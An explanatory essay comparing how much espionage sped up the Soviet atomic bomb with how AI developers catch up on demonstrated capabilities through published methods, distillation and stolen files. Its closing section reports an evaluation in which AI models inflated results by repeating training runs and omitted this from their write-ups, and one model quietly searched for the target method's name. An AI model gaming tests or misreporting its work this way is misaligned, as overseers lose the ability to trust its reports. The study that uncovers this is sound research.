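If spies saved the Soviets 18 months, as the committee estimated, the first Soviet test would have come in early 1951 without them, close to the dates that Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had given. This makes the estimate look plausible but doesn't independently confirm it, because those physicists had not allowed properly for the ore shortage or Stalin's methods and might have been nearly right by luck.

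The estimates of William Laurence, a New York Times science reporter who had covered the Manhattan Project from the inside, show how easily people could confuse the error in a forecast with the time espionage had saved. In November 1948 he predicted that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in about four years, which was more than three years too late. After Fuchs's arrest he wrote that the stolen information had saved the Soviet Union at least three years, almost exactly the error in his own forecast, and possibly as many as ten. In the same article, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted in part, he reported that Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos put the saving at a year or more.

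## Since 1992: Opened archives and the estimates of time saved

Laurence and the congressional staff estimated the value of stolen papers without knowing who in Moscow had read them or how they had been used. For four more decades the Soviet authorities gave outsiders no way to find out. According to The Moscow Times, their official position was that Soviet scientists had done all the work without help from intelligence. When Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* came out, Cathcart (1994) called it a book "we did not expect to read" in *Fear and loathing in the Soviet nuclear cellar*.

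### The quarrel over credit

In January 1989 Flerov, the physicist who had urged Stalin to start a bomb project in 1942, told a writer researching Fuchs that the spies had saved one or two years at most. According to the account published in Salon, he said Russian scientists still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium themselves. A few months later, in Moscow, he complained that the intelligence service was claiming far too much credit, then called Beria an uneducated thug on film. When the writer turned to see how the other veterans in the room were reacting, he found that someone had closed the folding doors between them and the camera.

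After the Soviet Union collapsed, the quarrel became public. Several retired intelligence officers gave interviews or wrote memoirs, including Alexander Feklisov, who had been Fuchs's controller in postwar Britain, and Pavel Sudoplatov, who had run the department that collated the atomic reports in 1945 and 1946. The KGB gave about 300 pages of documents to a Moscow institute for the history of science, which prepared most of them for publication in its journal. In the autumn of 1992 the Ministry of Atomic Power had the issue withdrawn. Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) that the ministry thought publishing two of the documents might violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One was the description Fuchs had supplied of the plutonium bomb.

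The ministry was responsible for the nuclear weapons industry, whose veterans were insisting that they had still had to do most of the work themselves despite the spies' help. Yet the ministry evidently believed that the stolen description could still help another country build a bomb 47 years later. Copies of the journal reached researchers anyway.

Khariton answered the intelligence veterans in December 1992 with an article in *Izvestia* whose title was a question: had Soviet nuclear weapons come from America, or had the country created them independently? In January 1993 he and Smirnov, a physicist who had also worked on Soviet weapons, lectured on the subject at the Kurchatov Institute. They pointed to what Soviet physicists had achieved before 1941, according to *Soviet scientists speak out*, one of several articles on the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that May.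 Another, *Dividing the glory of the fathers*, was by an *Izvestia* journalist who declined to take sides but presented unpublished material from Barkovsky, who had been an intelligence officer in London.

Sudoplatov claimed much more than his former colleagues. He said in his memoirs, quoted in The New York Review of Books, that the most vital information for the first Soviet bomb came from Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard, and that Bohr had encouraged them to share it. When a Moscow newspaper reported on the Soviet record of Bohr's interrogation, the director of the Russian state archives said it confirmed Sudoplatov's story. Russia's foreign intelligence service denied that any of these scientists had been agents. Holloway considered the claims dubious and pointed out that Bohr's answers had not gone beyond the Smyth Report.

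In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway wrote about the veterans' reunion at Dubna in 1996 and described a question behind the dispute that went beyond the reputations of the old men involved. Russians were asking whether their scientists had made a real contribution, or whether the country was condemned to a backwardness that it could overcome only by borrowing or stealing from the West.

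The two sides disagreed less about dates than their tone suggests. Khariton told Higgins that espionage had saved two or three years, which is more than most historians estimate. He also called Fuchs a great man and regretted that he had never been able to thank him, but he objected to the idea that spies had created the Soviet bomb. Both sides could have been right about what they had contributed, because stolen information can save a project years and still leave its scientists and engineers with nearly all the work.

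### What the documents settled

Holloway considered delaying his book until more of the archives opened, but decided to finish it. President Boris Yeltsin then set up a commission to declassify documents on the atomic project. *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* (Zhang, 2023) includes in its references twelve volumes of these documents, edited by Ryabev, the former minister, and published between 1998 and 2010. Ryabev also wrote a documentary history of the first bomb's design, *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001), with Goncharov, a Sarov physicist.

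The papers ended the argument by showing that Soviet designers had used a stolen design and that their leaders had known it. They also explained Kurchatov's famous intuition, which his deputy Igor Golovin had emphasized in the standard Soviet biography. Kurchatov's own reports on the intelligence showed that he often knew what the Americans were doing.

The documents gave less support to the intelligence veterans' accounts of the wartime years. Holloway called Sudoplatov's account of the project's wartime status "quite misleading". Kurchatov's complaint to Beria in September 1944 shows how little the leaders had done with the reports that Sudoplatov's colleagues had taken great risks to obtain.

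*History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* says the stolen papers were as valuable to the people developing reactors, uranium metal and equipment for separating isotopes as they were to the bomb designers. This weakens the common assumption that the spies helped only with the weapon, though that value is hard to measure, and most of the plants ran into trouble anyway.

Archives cannot show when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without spies, because they record what people ordered, built and complained about in the project that actually took place. Holloway warned that individual papers can mislead when officials select and release them without their context. In 2018 he told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that everything released since his book would change some things but not "the fundamental story".

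### Koval and Seborer

Two more American spies became widely known after most estimates of the time saved had been published, so those estimates may need revising if either spy contributed enough.

George Koval was born in Iowa and moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932. He returned to the United States in 1940 to work for Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge, and later to a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that supplied a component of the plutonium bomb. His job monitoring radiation took him into many parts of the sites. President Vladimir Putin posthumously made him a Hero of the Russian Federation in November 2007, and the Kremlin credited him with considerably shortening the time the Soviet Union needed to build a bomb.

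Koval could have been important because he worked in the factories, where Soviet intelligence was weakest. But Oak Ridge mainly produced enriched uranium, and the first Soviet bomb contained none. He may have reported something useful about Oak Ridge's pilot reactor for making plutonium. His access is well established, but the amount of time he saved is not, because the public case for his importance rests mainly on Russian official statements and military intelligence has kept most of its archives closed.

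By contrast, no government has boasted about Oscar Seborer. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him in September 2019 as the agent code-named GODSEND. Seborer, the son of Polish immigrants in New York, had studied electrical engineering before the Army sent him to Oak Ridge and, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. He worked there as a technician on the circuit that set off the bomb's explosives. In the early 1950s he left the United States with relatives and eventually settled in the Soviet Union. The FBI later secretly recorded a communist lawyer telling an informant that "Oscar was in New Mexico".

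In January 2020 The New York Times reported that Seborer's knowledge had probably surpassed that of the three known Los Alamos spies and had played a crucial role in the quick Soviet success. The laboratory's historian, Carr (2020), disagreed in *Oscar Seborer* and found no evidence of what Seborer had stolen. As a junior technician, Seborer would have known a few electronic components well but little or nothing about plutonium production, metallurgy or weapons physics. Carr judged his information roughly equal to Greenglass's and "merely supplemental" compared with that of Fuchs, who attended meetings across the laboratory and had also helped to design the diffusion plant.

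Carr worked for the laboratory that Seborer had stolen from, but his reasoning holds up. Some indirect evidence also supports him. If Shamberg is right that the stolen information did not cover detonation, which Seborer worked on, then either Seborer did not hand over the circuit or it never reached KB-11 in a useful form.

Some writers have also suspected another spy at Los Alamos, code-named Perseus. Carr reports a growing consensus that Perseus never existed.

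### The estimates compared

Historians cite Holloway's estimate most often. As Carnegie Quarterly reported it in 1995, the best estimates were that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The argument rests on the quality of Soviet physics. By 1941, Soviet scientists had made considerable progress in working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction, and they later developed a hydrogen bomb independently.

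Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador in Moscow, cites a lower range in *Catching Fuchs*, a review in History Today. The recent estimate he gives is that Fuchs brought the Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years, which he considers insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. The writer who interviewed Flerov considered two years significant, because the Americans had taken only about three to build their bomb.

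| Who | Time saved | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flerov, in Salon | One or two years at most; later, 18 months to two years | The same project without the spies' information | He worked on the bomb but never saw a stolen paper |
| Khariton, in Higgins | Two or three years | The whole programme without stolen plans | He was chief designer and saw the papers |
| Holloway, in Carnegie Quarterly | About 16 to 40 months, if the bomb had come in 1951 or 1952 | No intelligence about the American bomb | The strength of Soviet physics before and after the war |
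| Unnamed estimate, in History Today | Six months to two years | No help from Fuchs | Not stated |
| Zhang | No figure; "more resources and time" | No intelligence | Soviet scientists could have completed all the research themselves |
| Wellerstein | No figure | None | Soviet scientists redid the work, so the saving is hard to measure |

Two years fits all four numerical ranges and is not far from the 18-month minimum the congressional staff gave in 1951. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the estimates may go back to the opinions of a few Soviet physicists. Flerov and Khariton were colleagues, and Holloway interviewed them both for his book. Flerov also admitted that he could not say what information had saved the time or how.

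All the estimates also leave open whether, without spies, Stalin would have chosen the same reactor and whether the designers would have known from the start that the gun design fails with plutonium. Historians presumably assume that the bombing of Hiroshima and the publication of the Smyth Report still happened, since removing them would make a far larger difference, but they seldom say so.

Wellerstein doubts that anyone can put a number on the time saved. That is a good reason to distrust exact figures, but it does not mean that the saving was small. Scientists checking a method that others have used can still finish much sooner than those who have to find one. According to Braithwaite, the Soviet scientists freely admitted that intelligence had kept them off false trails.

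Khariton also wrote, in a passage that *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* quotes, that intelligence helped his colleagues avoid failure in the first test, which was of great political significance. This benefit is separate from any time saved before the test. If an original design had a one in three chance of failing and replacing the plutonium would have taken six months, copying a proven bomb would have saved two months on average. The actual saving would have been either nothing or six months, and avoiding a failure might also have saved lives.

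### Working the counterfactual

The critical path gives a way of testing these figures. For the Soviet bomb, the formula is

test date = the later of (plutonium ready, design ready) + time for assembly and the test.

The plutonium parts were ready less than a month before the test. Even if a spy had delivered a fully engineered design in 1946, KB-11 would still have had to wait three years for the plutonium, and could have tested the bomb a few weeks earlier at best.

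It is harder to say how long KB-11 would have needed without the design that the spies did deliver. Fuchs reported that the gun design would fail with plutonium. Without his warning, Soviet designers might have worked on a plutonium gun until they had enough plutonium to discover the problem themselves, as the Americans did. The Americans gave up their plutonium gun in July 1944 and tested an implosion bomb a year later.

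Soviet physicists might have discovered the problem in January 1948, a year after the experimental reactor started, by studying small samples from it. Or they might have had to wait until February 1949, when the chemical plant delivered its first concentrated plutonium. Both dates are assumptions, but the earlier one is plausible because Flerov and Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium and would have known to look for it in plutonium.

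The time they would then have needed to make implosion work is also an assumption. The Americans took 12 months, but a group at Los Alamos had been studying implosion since 1943, and the laboratory had an unusually strong staff. The table also includes results for 24 and 30 months. KB-11 took about 30 months to solve the main design problems with the stolen description. The plutonium date is August 1949 in every case.

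| Time needed to develop implosion | Delay if they discovered the problem in January 1948 | Delay if they discovered it in February 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 6 months |
| 24 months | 5 months | 18 months |
| 30 months | 11 months | 24 months |

Under the middle figure in the last column, work on implosion would begin in February 1949 and end in February 1951. The test would follow within the month, 18 months after the real one. In the top row of the other column, the designers would finish in January 1949, before the plutonium was ready, so the lack of a stolen design would not delay the test.

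The estimated savings range from zero to two years, which suggests that Khariton's estimate of two or three years was rather high if he meant the design alone. For his figure to be right, the designers would have to have been slower than the table assumes, or the plutonium would have to have been delayed too. Soviet theorists might also have studied implosion before they knew they needed it, as the physicists in Pennsylvania did, which would reduce all the figures.

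Help with plutonium could also have brought the test forward, but the time it saved can't simply be added to these savings. Suppose that without stolen information about reactors the plutonium had come a year later, in August 1950. If the missing design had caused no delay, the test would have come 12 months late. If the designers had needed until August 1951, the test would still have come 24 months late, not 36, because the plutonium would already have been available. The one-year delay is only an assumption, and probably too long, since Kurchatov would still have learned from the Smyth Report which kinds of plant had worked.

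The value of the stolen design also depended on how badly the Soviet plants ran. If they had delivered the plutonium in time for the test planned for January 1948, KB-11 would not have been ready, and each month of design work that Fuchs saved would have brought the test forward by a month.

If the crash programme had started later and then gone at the same pace, the plutonium, the design and the test would all have been delayed by the same amount. If Stalin had signed the August 1945 decree a year later, the test would have taken place in August 1950, however good the spies were.

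The real delay might have been somewhat shorter. Kurchatov's laboratory would have gone on working, and his colleagues had already found the German uranium in the summer of 1945. Prospectors might also have kept looking for ore, more slowly. But KB-11, the plutonium centre and most of the mines grew out of the crash programme, so this interim work could not have saved much time in building them.

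On this arithmetic, the demonstration saved more time than the spies if Stalin would otherwise have waited about three years longer to order a crash programme. He had let 46 months pass between the arrival of the British report in October 1941 and the decree, but most of those months were wartime, so this does not prove that he would have waited as long again in peacetime. If Soviet agents had reported a successful secret test in July 1945, he might have acted within a year, and the demonstration would then have saved less time than Khariton thought the spies had.

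*Carnegie Quarterly* takes up Holloway's question about the opposite possibility, that Stalin and Beria had listened to their spies before Hiroshima. If Stalin had ordered the crash programme when Kurchatov complained in September 1944, this would mainly have given the prospectors a head start, because the army still needed the engineers and machine tools, and the German uranium was still in Germany. The same arithmetic would put the test in about September 1948, because the order would have come eleven months before the actual decree, but it doesn't account for these shortages.

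### Britain and France as comparisons

Other countries also tried to build a bomb after the Americans did, with different kinds of help. Their efforts and the two periods of the Soviet project allow a rough comparison of how much espionage and the proof that the bomb worked each contributed.

| Help available | Country and period | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies, no demonstration | Soviet Union, October 1941 to August 1945 | No reactor or bomb after 46 months | War with Germany; the best reports came late |
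| Spies and demonstration | Soviet Union, August 1945 to August 1949 | Bomb after 48 months | Peace, American pressure, forced labour, captured uranium |
| Demonstration, no comparable spying | France, August 1945 to February 1960 | Bomb after 174 months | No decision to build one for years; some wartime experience |
| Demonstration and inside experience | Britain, January 1947 to October 1952 | Bomb after 69 months | Lower priority; reactor work began before the formal decision |

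The contrast between the Soviet project before and after Hiroshima is the most striking, because the country, its leader and many of its scientists were the same. After the demonstration, the project grew from about a thousand people to hundreds of thousands. But the war ended and the American threat emerged in the same month, and the stolen information had just become much better, so the comparison shows the combined effect of the demonstration and these other changes.

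Britain is the best check on the value of stolen designs, because it had better, firsthand information. About twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos. One of them, William Penney, later led the design of the British bomb, and Fuchs worked on it until his arrest. When the Americans ended the cooperation, these scientists still knew how the Nagasaki bomb worked. They did not have to wonder whether their information had been planted to mislead them, and they could explain it to their colleagues.

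Britain still took 21 months longer than the Soviet Union, counting from each government's order to proceed. British ministers had approved a reactor to produce plutonium in December 1945, more than a year before they secretly decided to make a bomb. If the British count starts with the reactor's approval, the gap is larger, and Britain took almost seven years.

The British team knew much less about making plutonium, because the Americans had kept nearly all of its members away from Hanford. The first production reactor, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England, started in October 1950, but the first plutonium metal followed only in the spring of 1952. Britain tested its bomb about 24 months after the reactor started, compared with fewer than 15 months in the Soviet Union. As in the Soviet Union, the bomb's designers depended on a plutonium factory, and the British designers' experience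 at Los Alamos could not solve its problems.

But this does not show that inside knowledge was useless, since Britain might have taken much longer without it. Its government was nearly bankrupt and had to divide scarce steel and engineers between the bomb, housing and exports. It had no prison labour to send to Windscale. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, many times more than worked on the British one. Britain did share in the ore from the Belgian Congo, so it avoided the uranium shortage that worried Kurchatov. The difference in priority is enough to explain why Britain was slower, and there is no way to remove its effect and measure how much the Los Alamos experience helped.

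France appears to offer historians a comparison case without espionage. French scientists knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked, and they could read the Smyth Report, which Goldschmidt considered invaluable. No French agent is known to have supplied anything like Fuchs's reports. France tested its first bomb on 13 February 1960, more than ten years after the Soviet Union.

Missing information does not explain most of those ten years. The French atomic energy commission, founded in October 1945, worked at first on reactors and research. Its scientific head, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist who refused to make weapons, and the government dismissed him in 1950. Ministers did not seriously discuss a bomb until December 1954, at a secret meeting under Pierre Mendès France, and in 1958 a later prime minister ordered preparations for a test. France took 62 months from the 1954 meeting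 to its first test, slightly less than Britain took.

Even that shorter period is an imperfect comparison. France had ordered plutonium reactors before 1954, and by then governments had released much more about atomic energy than the Smyth Report contained. Goldschmidt and several other French scientists had also worked in the wartime Anglo-Canadian project, so they had some inside experience, above all in plutonium chemistry.

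The French case is better evidence about the effect of the demonstration than about the effect of espionage. France's leaders learned that a bomb was possible in August 1945, at the same time as Stalin, but they did not order a crash programme. They were allied with the country that had the bomb and had less reason to fear it. A government that does not feel threatened can therefore leave proof that a weapon works unused for years. Stalin felt threatened, and he could make his whole economy serve the project.

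## 2024 to 2026: How AI developers have caught up with demonstrated capabilities

France learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible and took more than fourteen years to test one. AI developers have caught up with one another much faster. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reasoned about as well as one that the American company OpenAI had announced four months earlier.

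An AI developer can learn from a rival's demonstration, from published research or from stolen files. It can also question the rival's model over the internet and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who copies them has the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret and sell access to their models. The US government introduced chip export controls in October 2022 and has changed them several times since. They restrict sales to China of the most powerful chips for training and running AI.

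### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on that year's AIME, an exam for top American high-school mathematicians, while the company's earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12 percent. The preview version released to the public that day solved about 45 percent, so rivals could not at first check the highest score themselves.

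OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed that such a model could be built, and it also revealed part of the method. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more training and with more time spent thinking. The company published a few complete chains of thought, but not the algorithm, the data or the rewards.

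OpenAI also chose to show users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that the company did not want other developers to train their models on reasoning it had paid to produce.

DeepSeek released R1, its answer to o1, on 20 January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, write that o1 was the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. They note that other researchers had tried reinforcement learning, various kinds of search and grading each step of the reasoning, but that none had matched o1's general reasoning. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so it already had an important part of the method. The release of o1 probably helped mainly by showing that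 this line of work deserved a large investment.

Guo and colleagues began with DeepSeek's base model, V3-Base, which had learned to predict text but had no special training in reasoning. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers. A simple program checked whether each one was correct, by comparing the final result in mathematics or running tests on computer code, and whether it followed the required format. The training then compared each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

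advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

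This was enough to produce long reasoning without any examples of it. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on the AIME during training, and its answers grew longer although nobody had rewarded length. But the answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the researchers first trained the base model on thousands of readable worked examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on further examples.

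R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, slightly higher than the 17 December 2024 version of o1. It scored slightly lower than o1 on several knowledge tests and was little better than DeepSeek's previous model at software engineering.

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, but the version of o1 it matched was only about five weeks old. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of turning its base model into R1 at about $294,000. Most of the expense was the base model itself, which cost millions and which DeepSeek would have needed with or without o1. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how long R1 would have taken if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. DeepSeek's researchers were already working on reinforcement learning, so the demonstration may have saved them months rather than years.

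### What others did with the R1 paper

DeepSeek published much more than OpenAI had. It released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, and Guo and colleagues gave the formula, the rewards and the prompt they had used. They also described approaches that had failed, and explained that they had avoided using a second AI model to grade answers because the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Other developers could save time by skipping these approaches, though one team's failure does not prove that an idea is bad.

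DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or code. Within about a week of R1's release, the AI company Hugging Face had started a public project to rebuild the missing parts. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the method to train a small model on a number puzzle, and reported that the model learned to search for solutions and check its own work for about $30 of computing. Such small reproductions confirmed that the basic method worked outside DeepSeek, but they did not match R1, which also required a base model as strong as V3.

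The weights and the paper helped different people. Anyone with enough hardware could run R1 without understanding how DeepSeek had made it, while a rival laboratory with its own strong base model could apply the method without using R1's weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. It contrasts R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight Chinese models from 2026 that can do many of the coding tasks that made so much money for Anthropic, another leading American developer. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration, but if the claim is roughly right, R1 mattered more as a published method than as a product.

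### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese developers

DeepSeek's own experiments show why a developer might want to hide its model's reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained a much smaller model, from Alibaba's Qwen series, on reasoning that R1 had written. The smaller model scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, compared with 63.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Training the same small model directly with reinforcement learning, so that it learned to reason by trial and error, gave worse results.

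DeepSeek was entitled to distill its own model, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing ones. In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports the suggestion that DeepSeek built R1 "using weights distilled from o1". This wording is misleading because distillation produces a new model that behaves somewhat like the original, not a copy of the original's weights.

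In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues addressed part of the charge. They wrote that V3-Base had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it might have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They said they had not intentionally added OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of that training. This does not explain where all the worked examples for R1 came from. The paper's first version lists several ways of collecting them, including using R1-Zero's outputs, human editing, and prompting models that it does not name in that list.

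The success of R1-Zero is the best argument that DeepSeek did not need to copy o1's reasoning. R1-Zero was trained without worked examples and still gained 55 percentage points on the AIME, and other researchers reproduced this kind of learning on a small scale. OpenAI had also hidden most of what a copier would have wanted. But R1-Zero was built on V3-Base, which, according to Guo and colleagues, had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of that training text came from OpenAI's models, so those models may have helped DeepSeek whether or not it broke any rules.

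Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. It said DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders could not check the attribution.

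Even if the counts are right, they do not measure how much the companies gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could be useful if well chosen, despite being a small share of the total, because R1's training had started with only thousands of worked examples. Many of the millions of other exchanges may have been repetitive or never used. Anthropic also had an interest in the matter, since it was selling a competing product and argued in the same announcement that distillation strengthened the case for export controls.

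A company can distill a rival's model only once that model is available. Distillation can therefore bring the company close to the leader, but is unlikely to put it ahead unless the company also adds its own methods.

### Stolen files and poorly protected weights

The best-documented theft in AI involved data-centre technology rather than models. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips and connecting software in the data centres where Google trains its AI. Ding had founded one of the companies, and according to the indictment he had circulated a document about it that proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on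 seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

The verdict established that Ding took the files, but not whether they saved anyone time. His company would still have had to obtain thousands of chips and make them work together.

A thief who had the weights of a leading model, and enough chips to run it, would catch up with that model the same day, but would not automatically know how to train the next one. AI Frontiers notes that the files can take up terabytes, but that copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access.

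Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have defined five levels of security for model weights. The lowest protects against amateur hackers and indiscriminate attacks. The highest would have to withstand the world's most capable intelligence services, which can assign more than a thousand people to an operation for years. These services might recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or infer secrets from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

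Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to keep attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. Researchers had already recovered whole pieces of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries, which is a problem for companies that make their money by letting millions of people do the same. According to the article, it would also be hard to screen employees as strictly as a secret government project does, because by one count nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and because the best engineers can easily find work elsewhere. Nevo thought the strictest rules would need to cover only small groups, since most laboratory staff do not need to read the full weights.

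### How far behind the followers are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached its score on a common index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

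By the same method, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, exactly the time since OpenAI had announced o1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was 71 days behind, and Kimi K3, in July 2026, was 95. These lags show no steady trend. Raschka points out that closed developers may have had models at these levels for some time before releasing them, in which case the followers were further behind than these figures.

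The gap can look very different on a single skill. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow there, called it probably the most capable Chinese model and said Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American ones. A week later, the American and British governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One test measured whether models could develop a complete attack from a known software vulnerability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

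When the leaders improve quickly, a few months can make a large difference to a score, so a score less than half as high does not mean that K3 was years behind. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The research group Epoch AI got a similar result in October 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only after that result. Chinese open-weight models were about four months behind the American leaders, according to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight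 AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Measure | Date | Follower | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| General index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cyberattack tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4–7 months |

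Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring the gap over several years with one fixed set of tests, because people design each test for the models of its time. A test that separated models well in 2024 may be too easy to separate them in 2026. Followers can also train for tests that have been public for a while. The lags in the table are therefore most reliable for models released close together.

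The leading American developers also trail one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They described this as the closest Google had been to the lead since February.

### Are the followers short of chips or ideas?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chip shipments was. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Chinese companies would benefit from looser export controls, so they have a motive to blame chips. But admitting that its model was weaker does not help DeepSeek promote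 it, which makes the admission more believable.

The R1 paper mentions both kinds of shortage. Guo and colleagues thought a good base model needed three things to learn to reason: hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power. They had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, a problem that more or better hardware might ease. For tasks such as writing, they did not know how to build a reward that the model could not learn to cheat, and more chips alone would not have solved that.

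Amazon's position in Raschka's comparison suggests that chips are only part of the explanation. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of computing equipment and faces no export controls at home, yet its open-weight model was about three months further behind than that of Moonshot, which cannot get all the chips it wants. Amazon may have given the model less priority, or held back stronger ones.

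### An attempt to reinvent a method

The history of R1 cannot show how much DeepSeek gained from knowing that o1 worked, because no one can observe what DeepSeek would have done without knowing it. Experimenters can, however, hide a discovery from someone and see whether they make it again. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study in which Epoch AI did this with AI models instead of human researchers.

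The researchers chose a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They tested two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

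Neither technique came close to the improvement that SDPO gives. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35 percent of it, but also made training much slower. After correcting for this and excluding gains that did not come from the technique, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Even that seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement.

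Both models nevertheless reported progress. They had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their notes show they recognized this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all. The newer models were more capable than the older ones, but their training data also probably included the SDPO paper. Astra searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO" and built its method on a partial reconstruction of the technique, without mentioning this in its write-up. Its higher score could mean that AI had become better at invention within a few months, that Astra remembered the answer, or both. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but Owen and Bye think it was mostly memory.

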